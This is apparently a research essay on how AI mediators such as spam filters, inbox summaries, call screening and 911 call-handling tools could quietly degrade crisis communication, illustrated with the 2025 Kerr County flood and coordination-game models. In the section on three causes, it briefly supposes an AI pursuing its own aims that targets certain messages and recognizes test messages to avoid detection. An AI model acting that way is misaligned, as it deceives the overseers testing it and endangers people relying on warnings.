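# AI-mediated communication as a weak point in human crisis response

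## What does a crisis response need from its channels?

A crisis response is what a group of people does from the first sign of danger until they are out of its reach. Much of it consists of passing messages. In a flood, whoever sees the water rising has to tell someone who can act on it, and that person has to tell everyone else, often at night and with an hour or less to spare. AI systems have begun to handle some of this communication. They sort mail, shorten long threads, draft replies and, in some places, answer calls to emergency services. They can also lose, delay or change a message, and the sender and recipient may never find out.

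How much that matters depends on what messages have to accomplish in a crisis. One well-documented flood shows most of it.

### One night on the Guadalupe River

On July 4, 2025, flash flooding in central Texas killed at least 135 people, 117 of them in Kerr County, on the Guadalupe River. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) reconstructs the official warnings nearly minute by minute. AI plays no role in that account or in press reports of the same night, so the case is a baseline for where messages get lost when only people and fixed rules handle them.

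A crisis response first needs someone to notice the danger. Here, forecasters at the National Weather Service office for Austin and San Antonio saw the rain on radar and at 1:14 a.m. sent a flash flood warning to phones, radio and television across an area that included the riverside community of Hunt. The river at Hunt reached flood stage at about 3 a.m. and was above 37 feet by 5:10. Noticing the danger depends on accurate, recent readings, and these were limited. The river's South Fork, home to a girls' summer camp called Camp Mystic, had no gauges upstream of Hunt, and the county's gauges reported only every 15 minutes, with a further lag of six or seven minutes.

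People on the riverbank could see what the gauges missed. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported from a legislative hearing that a caller from the River Inn, a resort near the camp, told the sheriff's dispatch center about high water at 2:53 a.m. By 3:30 a family was on a roof asking for an air rescue. Two dispatchers were on duty. The forecasters wanted this kind of report. They started phoning the county at about 3:38 but didn't reach the sheriff's office until 4:32 or the county's emergency management coordinator until 6:19. For almost an hour while they tried to get through, the sheriff's office had the eyewitness reports and the forecasters had the radar picture, but they couldn't combine them. Such reports need a channel where someone picks up and can answer questions, which no broadcast provides.

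Whoever receives a warning then has to believe it. The coordinator later told legislators that the data had given no clear sign of a catastrophe. Such disbelief is common. *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* (Mileti and Sorensen, 2015) draws on decades of research to report that people rarely panic, that they first think this is not happening to them, and that they look for confirmation and pass the news on before acting. A channel helps if it proves where a message came from and lets people check it against a second source. The federal phone-alert system does the first by authenticating each alert before sending it.

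To warn everyone else, a channel must reach many people quickly. CBS News reported that Kerr County had no outdoor sirens. The county had CodeRED, which sent recorded calls and texts to people who had signed up. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked for a CodeRED message telling Hunt to find higher ground, and a dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. Lawmakers heard that approval took one minute and that the message then waited another 40. But Good Morning America (2025) put the county's delay at nearly six hours, and the manager of the River Inn told KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station, that his first alert came at about 5:30, after the water had begun to recede.

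The two officials who should have been making decisions were asleep. The coordinator woke at about 5:30 a.m. because a colleague in the city of Kerrville phoned his wife. In Kendall County, the coordinator was up at midnight, kept in touch with the sheriff and opened the emergency operations center at 4 a.m. A channel to a decision-maker should give the sender some sign that the message has reached someone who is awake. Email, which the weather office sent to its list of about 1,970 partner contacts at 2:45 a.m., gives no such sign.

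People who receive a warning still have to act on it, and its wording can affect what they do. From 3:35 a.m., the full text of the flash flood warnings included an instruction to move to higher ground. The shortened text on phones left that out at 3:35, 4:03 and 5:34. It described the situation as dangerous and included an instruction not to travel unless fleeing a flood area or under an evacuation order, which someone in a riverside cabin might well have read as advice to stay put. Mileti and Sorensen say any warning should state who it is from, what the threat is, where it is, what to do and by when, and when the message expires. They caution that very short messages mostly lead people to look for more information.

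Somebody also has to correct errors. A correction has to reach everyone who heard the earlier version, and preferably everyone who should have heard it. At 3:33 the forecasters predicted moderate flooding at Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream of Hunt, and at 4:46 they raised the forecast to major flooding. Both notices were river flood warnings, which the alerting system does not send to phones, broadcast alerts or weather radio. Kerrville's first phone warning came at 5:34, an estimated 26 minutes before the river there reached flood stage.

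The weather service credits its 1:14 warning with 106 minutes of lead time at Hunt, well above its goal of 65. Lead time is measured from when the warning is sent to when the flood arrives. Mileti and Sorensen count three delays: the time before anyone issues a warning, the time it takes to spread, and the time between receiving it and acting. Lead time doesn't account for the last two, so 106 minutes was the most that warning could have given anyone at Hunt. By his own account, the River Inn's manager had none of that time. No single channel shortens every delay. Phone alerts cover a wide area in under ten minutes but carry very little detail, while officials going street by street can explain a good deal but may need more than an hour. The guide therefore recommends at least five channels for a first warning.

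Communication channels were only part of the problem. In their final report, investigators for the Texas Legislature described communication lapses between state and local authorities. They also found that Camp Mystic, where 27 campers and counselors died, lacked the written emergency plans that the state requires (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

### What an AI system can do to a message

The usual name for AI in this position comes from Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020). They define the term as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. This covers autocorrect and Gmail's suggested replies, but they exclude news feeds, email filters and other ranking tools, arguing that including them would make the definition too broad to guide research.

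That definition suits the study of how people come across to one another, but it leaves out too much for a crisis, where a filter can stop a warning altogether. A crisis calls for a wider definition that covers communication between people in which an AI system selects, orders, changes, writes or answers messages on someone's behalf. The system is then a mediator between sender and receiver. This definition includes a chatbot that answers the phone for a sheriff's office, but not one that speaks for nobody.

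A mediator can do five things to a message. Kerr County had a version of each, without any AI.

- It can route the message, which settles who gets it. The river flood warnings went to websites and subscribers, and so missed most of Kerrville.
- It can filter, which settles whether the message goes any further. The lowest grade of flash flood warning never triggers a phone alert, and the Austin and San Antonio office had taken to labeling all its warnings above that grade to get them through.
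- It can rank. Two dispatchers with a roof rescue, an RV park and a summer camp on the line have to take somebody first.
- It can summarize, as the phone text did when it dropped the higher ground.
- It can answer in a person's place. The dispatcher's "stand by" told the firefighter that a human had the request in hand. The same words from a machine might mean only that the machine had it.

Hancock and colleagues also sort these systems by autonomy, meaning how much the AI does without supervision. This is probably the distinction that matters most in a crisis, because a person who picks a suggested reply has at least read it, while messages discarded by a filter go unread.

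### Chokepoints

A bad mediator does limited harm if messages can take another route. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why networks often have no other route. Newcomers tend to connect where most others already are, a service becomes more valuable with each new user, and operators save money by routing everything through a central hub. Once a hub exists, it is hard to leave because a user who switches to a rival needs everyone else to switch too.

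They use "chokepoint effect" to mean a government's capacity to limit or punish other parties' use of a hub. In the standard example, given by Lawfare, the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international transfers, to cut off Iranian banks in 2012. More generally, a chokepoint is a point that most messages must pass through and that has few substitutes, and it can matter even when no one intends harm. The Kerr County sheriff's office was one on the night of the flood, since residents' calls for help, the forecasters' questions and the firefighter's request all ended up there.

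### Quiet degradation and loud failure

A loud failure is a breakdown that users notice at once, such as a dead phone line or an Iranian bank's loss of access to SWIFT. Quiet degradation is a loss of speed, reach or accuracy that users do not notice while the channel still seems to work.

The flood had both failures that people could notice and failures that they couldn't. The forecasters knew their calls were going unanswered, so at 4:03, about 25 minutes after the first attempt, they stopped waiting for eyewitnesses and raised their warning to a flash flood emergency based on radar and rain gauges alone. People in Kerrville couldn't tell whether their phones were silent because no flood was coming or because the warning was in a category that isn't sent to phones.

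Even the people who monitor a channel can miss this. NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, objected to judging a single event by the 65-minute goal and pointed to an average of 99 minutes across 43 flash floods in those days. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General replied that an average hides differences between communities. The 99-minute average would not have shown Kerrville's 26 minutes.

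Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, argues that placing AI between people makes unnoticed errors more likely to persist. In ordinary conversation people stop to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, according to earlier research that the paper cites, and they do so less readily when they know they are talking to a machine. Designers can build a system that asks when a message is unclear, so the paper's claim that an AI link cannot notice its own misreading seems too strong. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that each AI link removes a point where a puzzled human might have asked, "Do you mean now?" The paper is conceptual, and its main example is an invented case in which a chain of assistants turns a head of state's vague request into a military directive.

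### Three causes, and the question they raise

Quiet degradation can begin with a fault, such as a software error or a sorting rule with an unwanted effect. It can also come from misuse by the people who control the mediator or by someone who breaks into it. The remaining possible cause is an AI pursuing its own aims, and the case for taking that seriously rests on separate evidence.

A fault, deliberate misuse, and an AI pursuing its own aims all look alike to the person waiting for a message, but they differ in how one might catch them. A fault affects whatever message happens to trigger it, so test messages have a fair chance of revealing it. Someone misusing a mediator picks targets, so a test from an uninteresting sender may pass untouched. An AI with its own aims might both pick targets and recognize the test.

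No study has directly measured how far an AI system's position as a mediator lets it weaken a group's response to a crisis, by fault or by design, without anyone noticing. Researchers cannot withhold flood warnings from half a valley to test the effect, and users make few complaints about losses they do not notice. Investigators could reconstruct what happened that night in Kerr County because the forecasters logged their calls and recordings of the dispatch radio survived, but an AI mediator may or may not leave similar records.

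The research is also young. For *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of assistants built around one user that come to involve other people. (LLMs, or large language models, are the text-generating systems behind chatbots.) They screened 3,470 records going back to 2022 and kept 58 studies. They included both observed harms and harms that a study had only argued for.

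Most of the evidence therefore comes from related areas, including coordination theory, small-group experiments, and records of content moderation, network outages and failed emergency systems. Each resembles an AI mediator only in some respects. A phone outage, for instance, is good evidence of what people do without a channel, but poor evidence of what they do when a channel only seems to work.

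## How much communication already passes through AI?

In late 2026, AI systems handle a great deal of the world's email, some of its phone calls and a growing share of calls to American emergency centers. They seem to play almost no part in delivering official alerts to phones. It is harder to tell how much people rely on these systems, because companies announce how many people have access to a feature far more often than how many use it.

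### Email

Spam filtering is probably the most widespread use of AI in email, and the one people think about least. *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google's announcement of Gmail's 2026 features, mentions AI-powered spam blocking as something Gmail already had. Gmail has three billion users, and the filter is on by default. It moves rejected messages to a folder that the recipient has to think of opening, and usually neither the sender nor the recipient is notified.

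Gmail's 2026 features work on the mail that gets past the filter. They write short summaries of long threads, suggest replies in the user's own style and draft messages from a prompt. At launch on January 8, they worked only in English and in the United States, according to *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026). eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gmail ‘AI Summaries’ to 1B+ Users Worldwide* (2026) reported that by June Google was extending the summaries to free and paid accounts around the world, in eight languages. The summary appears above the original messages. Users can opt out only by switching off other features too, including links to Google's task list and file storage, which is presumably reason enough for many people to leave the summaries on.

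AI Inbox, a separate tab in Gmail, turns the user's mail into a briefing and a to-do list. To choose what goes at the top, it identifies important senders, or VIPs. Google lists three signals it uses, which are how often the user emails someone, whether that person is in the user's contacts, and what relationships it infers from message content. At launch only a group of testers had it. In June, eWeek reported that Gmail's inbox-wide summaries were still available only to paying subscribers in the United States.

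A stranger's warning has none of those signals. Suppose the manager of a riverside inn emails the camps downstream, using addresses from their websites. The camps have never written to the inn, haven't saved its address, and have no old messages that a system could use to infer a connection. Official mail might not do much better, because the signal Google describes depends on whom the user writes to, and most of the partners on the weather service's mailing list probably never write back.

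The content could still raise the message's ranking. Google's examples of high-stakes items are a bill due tomorrow and a dentist's reminder, so deadlines evidently matter. But an unknown sender insisting on immediate action is also typical of scams, and a system tuned to keep scams out may well rank such a message lower. These are inferences from Google's description, which may not name every signal. An easy test would be to send the same flood warning from a saved contact and from a new address, then compare where each one appears.

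Microsoft's Copilot does similar work in Outlook, the email program that many offices use. It summarizes threads, drafts replies and can mark messages as high or low priority, while the originals stay in the mailbox. The employer's license and settings largely determine whether a worker has these features, so the person reading a summary may have had no say in whether they were turned on.

### Phones, and assistants that run the inbox

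In 2024, Apple introduced notification summaries, which replace a stack of notifications with a line or two of text. Gmail shows its summary on the same screen as the thread, but a locked iPhone shows only the summary until the user taps to see the originals. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025, after they had produced false headlines, and later brought them back as an option. Priority Messages, in Apple's Mail app, only reorders the inbox, moving messages that the software rates as time-sensitive to the top and leaving the rest below.

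Call screening acts before the phone rings. Since 2025, iPhones have been able to use an automated voice to ask unknown callers for their name and reason for calling, then show the answer as text so the owner can decide whether to pick up. Google has offered a version on its Pixel phones since 2018. Most people with an urgent message can answer the prompt, but if a caller hangs up on hearing the automated voice, the phone may never ring. Recorded calls, such as those from Kerr County's CodeRED system, are more likely to run into trouble because a recording can't answer a question. The screening software might transcribe the recording and show the owner a clear warning, or it might treat the call as junk. A county that depends on such calls could find out by placing a few to phones with screening switched on.

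Some people have gone further and stopped reading their inbox. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes letting assistants from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic pick out the emails that need attention. Siegler also checked the inbox at first, but after a few months was content to leave it to the assistants, having found them very good at separating what matters from noise and spam. Siegler still wants to know what goes out under Siegler's name, and so turns down the replies the assistants draft. That is understandable, but in a crisis an email that the assistant fails to mention is probably more dangerous than a bad reply.

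This is one enthusiast's account and shows only that the practice exists. In another, TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went* (September 2026), the writer told ChatGPT to watch a Gmail account and interrupt only when a message created an actual obligation. People write such rules for ordinary afternoons, and this one is reasonable for that purpose, but it could miss a neighbor's note that the river looks high, because the note creates no obligation in the usual sense.

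The two arrangements also differ in how easily the user would notice a crash. Siegler gets a summary every morning and would soon notice if one were missing. If an assistant sends a message only when something important arrives, a crash looks just like a quiet day. People in Kerrville faced the same ambiguity when their phones stayed silent.

The table sets out how these products compare. Its last two columns are inferences from how each product works.

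| Product | Where the original is | On by default? | If it stops working | If it makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail thread summary | Under the summary | Yes, where Google offers it | The user reads the thread | The user may not scroll down |
| Gmail AI Inbox | In the ordinary inbox, on another tab | No; it needed a paid US plan in June 2026 | The user goes back to the ordinary inbox | The message waits, unseen |
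| Apple notification summary | One tap away | Depends on the app and software version | The full notifications appear | The user may not tap |
| Apple Priority Messages | In the list below | Depends on the user's settings | The inbox keeps its usual order | An urgent message sits lower down |
| Outlook Copilot | In the mailbox | Depends on license and employer | The user reads the mail | The user may trust the summary or label |
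| Call screening | On screen, as text | Usually the owner's choice | The phone probably rings as before | The phone may never ring |
| Inbox assistant | In an inbox that nobody is checking | No; the user sets it up | Silence, or a missing briefing | Silence |

Most of these products are fairly safe when they stop working. If a summary fails to load, for example, the reader goes back to the original message. They are more dangerous when they keep running but leave something out, because the user has no particular reason to look further.

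### Emergency calls

Emergency centers turn to AI largely because they are short of staff. Duncan (2026), in *America's 911 System Is Facing Its Own Emergency*, describes a woman in Oakland, California, who began bleeding heavily on July 4, 2023, a few weeks after a postpartum hemorrhage. She and her husband both called 911 repeatedly, but nobody answered. A fair assessment of AI in these centers has to compare it with unanswered calls like theirs, as well as with a rested call-taker who answers at once.

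Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reported in August that some short-staffed centers had turned to AI to answer their non-emergency lines, where people report noise, lost property or blocked driveways. The same month, Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) described a phased rollout at Westcomm Regional Dispatch, with support for several languages.

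NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, held a symposium, visited four sites and interviewed 14 leaders of 911 centers. It credits AI tools with cutting non-emergency call volume by up to 40 percent at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado, and by 36 percent on average in Monterey County, California. A reduction that large could matter a good deal in a room with two people, which is what Kerr County had on the night of the flood.

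A drop in call volume is less informative about what happened to the calls, because people who got an answer and people who gave up on the automated system both reduce the count. People will also report some emergencies on the non-emergency line, because the start of a disaster often sounds like a nuisance. Someone who sees water creeping over a road might well call that line to avoid bothering anyone. The caller has no choice but to talk to the automated system, and a human hears the report only if the system passes it on. A dispatcher who takes three such calls in ten minutes may recognize that they are related. Software could do this too, perhaps better than a tired dispatcher, but only if someone has designed it to.

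New Orleans lets AI take some 911 calls under narrow conditions. According to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), the city's 911 agency had to clarify the rules after a newspaper headline suggested that AI would answer calls instead of people. The tool, made by Carbyne, can step in only when all call-takers are busy and the caller is within about 200 meters of a crash that someone has already reported. It determines whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, it can give the caller information or an update. Otherwise the call goes to a human. The agency says it has used the tool for about two years, only for this type of call, and has safeguards so that callers can reach a person.

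The logic is sound, because one crash on a busy street can bring in many calls that add no new information. But some callers will have something to add. If one of the cars has since caught fire, the call still concerns a known crash, and a good outcome depends on the tool detecting the change. The location rule is also loose. A circle with a radius of 200 meters covers about 31 acres, which in a city is large enough to include an unrelated emergency. The tool will probably be available most often during major events, because that is when call-takers are most likely to all be busy. Without it, though, every one of these callers would have to wait.

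Seattle's fire department uses AI to analyze medical 911 calls, though apparently not to answer them. EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) revealed in June that the department had done this for more than two years without disclosing it. A follow-up in November, EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), reported that a 2019 memo had warned of possible bias based on accents, disabilities and race. The department had not addressed the warning when it began using the technology on live calls in 2023. Experts have called for the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

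Researchers in Copenhagen have already tested AI that listens in on emergency calls. If a call-taker in Seattle still hears everything the caller says, an AI outage would do little harm. A skewed analysis would be much harder to catch. If the system did worse with certain accents and call-takers gave some weight to its output, the affected callers might get slower help or the wrong help. They would be unlikely to suspect the AI, because nobody had told them about it. Finding that kind of error takes an outside comparison across many calls, which secrecy makes very unlikely.

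### What people actually use

In March 2025, *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?*, a one-page guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, described AI as a decision-support tool that centers were gradually adopting. Later that year, Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* drew on a survey of 1,379 people who work in such centers and reported growing use of transcription, translation and triage tools.

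The newest figures are from December 4, 2026. *Survey* (Carey, 2026) reports that 42 percent of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) puts the share at two-thirds. Both seem to describe the same survey, by the professional association APCO International and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to 911 centers. The figures probably differ because "exploring" can include centers that have only read about AI.

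The 42 percent includes both centers that already use AI on live calls and centers that are still considering it. On these figures, the share already using it is at most 42 percent and may be much lower. The respondents were also individuals, some of whom may work at the same center, so the share of respondents may not equal the share of centers.

Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks, such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. Translation differs from the others because a call-taker who needs it can't check it, whereas they can check a transcript against what the caller just said. If the software translates "he isn't breathing" as "he isn't well," the conversation continues and neither person has any way of knowing about the mistake.

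Outside the call centers, emergency managers, who plan for disasters and coordinate the response, have many AI products to choose from. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies in a market search between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 40 percent are general-purpose products not designed for emergencies, such as meeting assistants and customer-service software. The search favored companies with a strong online presence.

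The RAND team did not observe which products anyone uses or how well they work. Its report instead cites a 2025 national survey, in which 11 percent of local emergency management offices had an AI resource in house and fewer than a quarter had access to any. Among state offices, 58 percent had some access, but only 3 percent passed AI resources on to local or tribal offices. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. The survey is more than a year old, and access has probably grown since. It still suggests that rural counties, which may have only two people on duty when a flood hits, will be among the last to get these tools.

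The most common weakness of these products is their dependence on an internet connection. About 78 percent need a continuous connection, and another 11 percent can tolerate short interruptions. If a storm took down the connection, most of these products would stop working. Users would notice the failure quickly, but getting the product running again may take longer, since 68 percent of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help.

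Figures for personal email are weaker still. eWeek's estimate that Gmail summaries could be relevant to 1.5 billion people is based on Gmail's size and the languages offered, so it counts people who might see a summary. Google has released one figure about behavior. Munis reports that 70 percent of business users who use Google's drafting tool took the suggested text. That shows people often accept a draft once they have asked for one, but not how many ask. No comparable figure shows how many people read a summary and skip the thread, which would be more useful for understanding a crisis because it would show how often people rely on the AI's version alone.

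### How few companies and models?

A count of 717 companies can overstate how independent their products are. Jensen and colleagues found that 19 percent of products are add-ons that work only with another product, and that 88 percent run at least partly on the supplier's computers and reach the customer over the internet. Their report doesn't count the AI models underneath. Readers would need that count to judge the risk of a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several tools that were thought to be separate. For example, a dozen differently branded products for drafting alerts could all send their text to the same model.

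Personal email relies on a small number of companies for both its software and its AI models. Google, Microsoft and Apple supply much of the email software. Microsoft built Copilot mainly on OpenAI's models and has since added Anthropic's. Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini, which already powers the new Gmail. If Apple uses those models for its summaries, someone who reads summaries of the same message in Gmail and on an iPhone's lock screen could be reading the output of two closely related systems.

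Siegler's three assistants come from different companies, so an important email that one overlooks may still appear in another's summary. But they appear to read the same Gmail account, so all three might miss a message that Gmail has already sent to spam.

The market for 911 software is smaller. *Reimagining 911* (Peluso, 2026), a trade magazine article on new call-handling technology, features Motorola Solutions, Axon, Carbyne and Hyper. That list may overstate the number of independent suppliers, because Axon announced in 2025 that it would buy Carbyne. The list also doesn't measure market share, and reliable figures for that are hard to find.

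A supplier's market share may not matter to any one caller, since someone at the scene of a crash in New Orleans cannot choose a different 911. The call center was a chokepoint long before it bought any AI, and any system that answers its phones becomes one too, even if the supplier has no other customers. When a few suppliers serve many cities, the same fault could also reach many of those cities on the same day. Overloaded centers usually send their calls to a neighboring center, which helps less if the neighbor runs the same software.

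### Official alerts

Official alerts to phones have so far mostly not passed through AI. Jensen and colleagues examined mass notification platforms such as CodeRED, which officials use to send alerts by text, voice, email, siren and app. Most of these platforms use machine learning to detect and assess threats, but deliver messages according to fixed rules. Some products have begun using generative AI to compose, shorten or translate alerts for officials to send.

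That role is modest but not trivial. The incomplete phone text in the Guadalupe flood also went wrong at the writing stage, while the delivery system worked as intended. An AI tool that drafts warnings could repeat such an omission in every county that uses it. It could also prevent such omissions, since a checklist of what a warning must contain is easy to automate.

In the last step, the federal system sends alerts to phones by cell broadcast, a one-way message from phone masts to every compatible phone in range. These alerts don't pass through a mail or messaging app, so the summaries and priority lists described above have no obvious way to affect them. This is also an inference from the design, and phone makers could change how phones handle alerts with a software update. Further along the chain, AI already handles some alerts. Jensen and colleagues list a product called BEACON that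 captures government alerts and rebroadcasts them on radio, television and streaming services, using AI to read the text aloud in several languages. People who rely on the Spanish version receive the alert in the AI's wording.

Cell broadcast, however, carries only part of what officials send. CodeRED's texts and recorded calls, the weather office's email to its partners and a sheriff's post on social media all travel as ordinary messages. They pass through whatever filter, summary tool, screening service or assistant is switched on at the recipient's end. A county can therefore have AI in its warning system without buying any, and its officials have no practical way of knowing what each resident's phone does with the message.

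## How can small losses of information stop a group from acting?

If filters on people's phones hide one flood warning in a hundred, about one household in a hundred goes unwarned. The harm stays that small as long as each household can save itself by walking uphill. It can be much larger when people need one another, for instance when a rescue takes twelve people or nobody wants to be in the water alone. A few lost messages can then keep even people who received theirs from acting. Game theorists and sociologists have studied this with models small enough to work through by hand.

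### Two generals and a messenger

The usual starting point is the coordinated attack problem, which Morris and Shin (1996) describe in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. Two divisions of an army are on hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. If both attack at dawn and the enemy is unprepared, they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The first general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends a messenger across the valley, where the enemy may capture him.

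Suppose the first general's messenger reaches the second general. The first general can't tell that he arrived and won't risk attacking alone, so the second general sends a messenger back. If this one arrives too, the second general can't tell whether the first has the reply. The first general can send a third messenger to confirm it, but then he won't know whether that messenger arrived. However many get through, whoever sent the last one has a reason to wait, so generals who refuse any risk of attacking alone never attack.

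The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each messenger adds one level of this knowledge, but the generals need all of the levels.

No emergency manager would refuse all risk in this way. But the problem remained even when Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, dropped that requirement and let the players weigh likely gains against likely losses.

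### The electronic mail game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives a version with numbers. Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner together wherever their favorite chef is cooking. There is a 51 percent chance that the chef is at restaurant A and a 49 percent chance that the chef is at restaurant B. Only Lizzi finds out which. Going to B alone is expensive because of parking.

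| | Both go to A | Both go to B | They split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef at A | 2 each | 0 each | 0 for the one at A, −4 for the one at B |
| Chef at B | 0 each | 2 each | 0 for the one at A, −4 for the one at B |

A is the safe choice. Someone who knows the chef is at B should go there only if she is more than two-thirds sure her friend will come too, because below that the possible loss of 4 outweighs the possible gain of 2.

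If the chef is at B, Lizzi's computer emails Joanna's, which automatically sends a confirmation. Lizzi's computer then confirms that confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has, say, a 1 percent chance of getting lost.

- Joanna has received nothing. Either the chef is at A (51 percent), or he is at B and the email went missing (0.49 percent). She is about 99 percent sure that he is at A, and goes there.
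- Lizzi has sent her email but has no confirmation. Either the email went missing (1 percent) or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (0.99 percent). The odds are slightly worse than even that Joanna knows. Lizzi needs to be two-thirds sure, so she goes to A, although she knows the chef is at B.
- Joanna has received the email and confirmed it, but heard nothing more. Either her confirmation went missing, in which case Lizzi is on her way to A, or Lizzi's next message did. The odds are the same as before, and Joanna goes to A.

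The same reasoning applies to an exchange of any length. With a 1 percent loss rate, the computers would send 100 messages on average before one failed, and both women would still go to A. More reliable email doesn't help, because if the chance of loss is ε, the chance that the earlier of the two messages was lost is 1/(2 − ε), which is more than half however small ε is.

The same problem can arise when two people must launch a boat together instead of meeting for dinner at B. Both know the river is rising, and each knows that the other knows, yet both stay at home. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the problem can also persist in larger groups whose members meet in public but never all at once.

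### Why people usually do better

This is hard to believe as a prediction about real people, and Rubinstein thought so too. After seventeen messages, most of us would go to B. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Harvey Lederman, is that the argument works only if each player takes it for granted that the other is perfectly rational, and that both take this for granted. If Joanna thinks Lizzi may well go to B after a couple of messages without working through the rest of the reasoning, Joanna has a good reason to go too.

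Morris and Shin offer another solution, which is to send one message and no confirmations. Suppose a joint attack is worth 1 to each general and attacking alone is worth −10. The first general then needs to be about 91 percent sure that the other will attack. If everyone understands that no reply is coming, a general who sends one message over a 99 percent reliable route is 99 percent sure, and attacks. If the generals expect a confirmation and none arrives, their confidence drops to about 50 percent. Automatic receipts may therefore do some harm as well as good, because people who have learned to expect one may hesitate when it doesn't arrive.

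Who bears the loss from a failed attack also matters. If both generals suffer equally when one attacks alone, each needs to be only about 48 percent sure that the other will attack, and even a general who has received no confirmation is just sure enough. A joint attack then becomes possible under any pattern of messages, provided the enemy is unlikely to be prepared. A fire crew under one command is closer to this case, while residents deciding whether to risk their own boats are closer to the original one.

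All of these results assume that the players know how often messages go missing, which they don't under quiet degradation. Suppose a new filter raises the loss rate from 1 percent to 30 percent and nobody finds out. The first general still attacks on the basis of one message, and attacks alone 30 percent of the time. The general expects an average payoff of 0.89 per attack, but the actual average is −2.3. In a flood, people who wrongly trust a bad channel may go out alone, which can be a worse mistake than holding back, as people do when they know the channel is bad.

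### Who knows that the others know?

In his work on communication networks, Michael Chwe explains why it matters who talks to whom, even when everyone has the essential facts. This example adapts one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from his work. Four neighbors, Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee, are each willing to take a boat out if at least three of them go. Each has talked to two of the others, in a ring: Ana with Ben, Ben with Cal, Cal with Dee, and Dee with Ana.

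Ana knows that she, Ben and Dee are willing, which makes three. But Ben hasn't talked to Dee. If Cal turned out to be unwilling, Ben would know of only one willing partner, Ana, and would stay at home. Ana hasn't talked to Cal, so she can't rule this out, and she stays at home. The others are in the same position, so all four stay at home even though they are all willing and each knows there are enough of them.

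If Ana talks to Cal instead of Dee, there are still four conversations, but Ana, Ben and Cal have all talked to one another. Their willingness is therefore common knowledge among the three of them, and they go.

A group message normally creates common knowledge in one step, because everyone can see who else is on it. AI summaries could prevent this even when everyone still receives the message. Suppose Ana's assistant puts the boat plan at the top of her summary. She knows the plan, but she doesn't know whether Ben's assistant mentioned it briefly, put it below a delivery notice or left it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a public announcement can fail to create common knowledge merely because some people suspect that others didn't hear or understand it. Testing whether each resident received the facts would not detect this problem.

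Chwe also compared close friends with acquaintances. Close friends tend to know one another, so they quickly form small groups with common knowledge, which works well when a few people are enough. News travels further through acquaintances, which matters more when people won't act until many others do. Ranking that favors the people a user writes to most, as in Gmail's AI Inbox, would probably do little harm to communication among the friends who start a response, but more to communication with the acquaintances needed to make it big enough.

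### Chains of people who wait for one another

People often decide whether to act by watching what others do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, migration and bystanders deciding whether to help.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 acts unprompted. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have joined. Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with a second person whose threshold was 2. The first person still acts, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody else joins.

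A lost message can have the same effect. If the person with threshold 1 never hears that someone has started, only one person out of 100 acts, even if the other 98 have working phones and intend to help.

The effect of a missed message depends on who misses it. If the person with threshold 99 does, the group loses only that member. Averaged over everyone who could miss it, one missed message leaves about half the group inactive. If each person independently has a 99 percent chance of hearing about the others, all 100 act only 37 percent of the time, and the average turnout is 63. If they had all been willing to act alone, the average would have been 99.

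Granovetter also imagined newspapers describing one of his two crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the crowds are almost identical. Investigators could make the same mistake after a failed evacuation, blaming apathy when the cause was that a filter had removed information.

Thresholds evenly spaced from 0 to 99 are artificial, and real groups can tolerate more disruption. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups of 100 people with thresholds clustered around 25. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. When people occasionally acted too early or held back too long, with an average error rate of 3 percent, nearly everyone joined within 25 rounds, because some of those who acted early filled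 gaps between thresholds.

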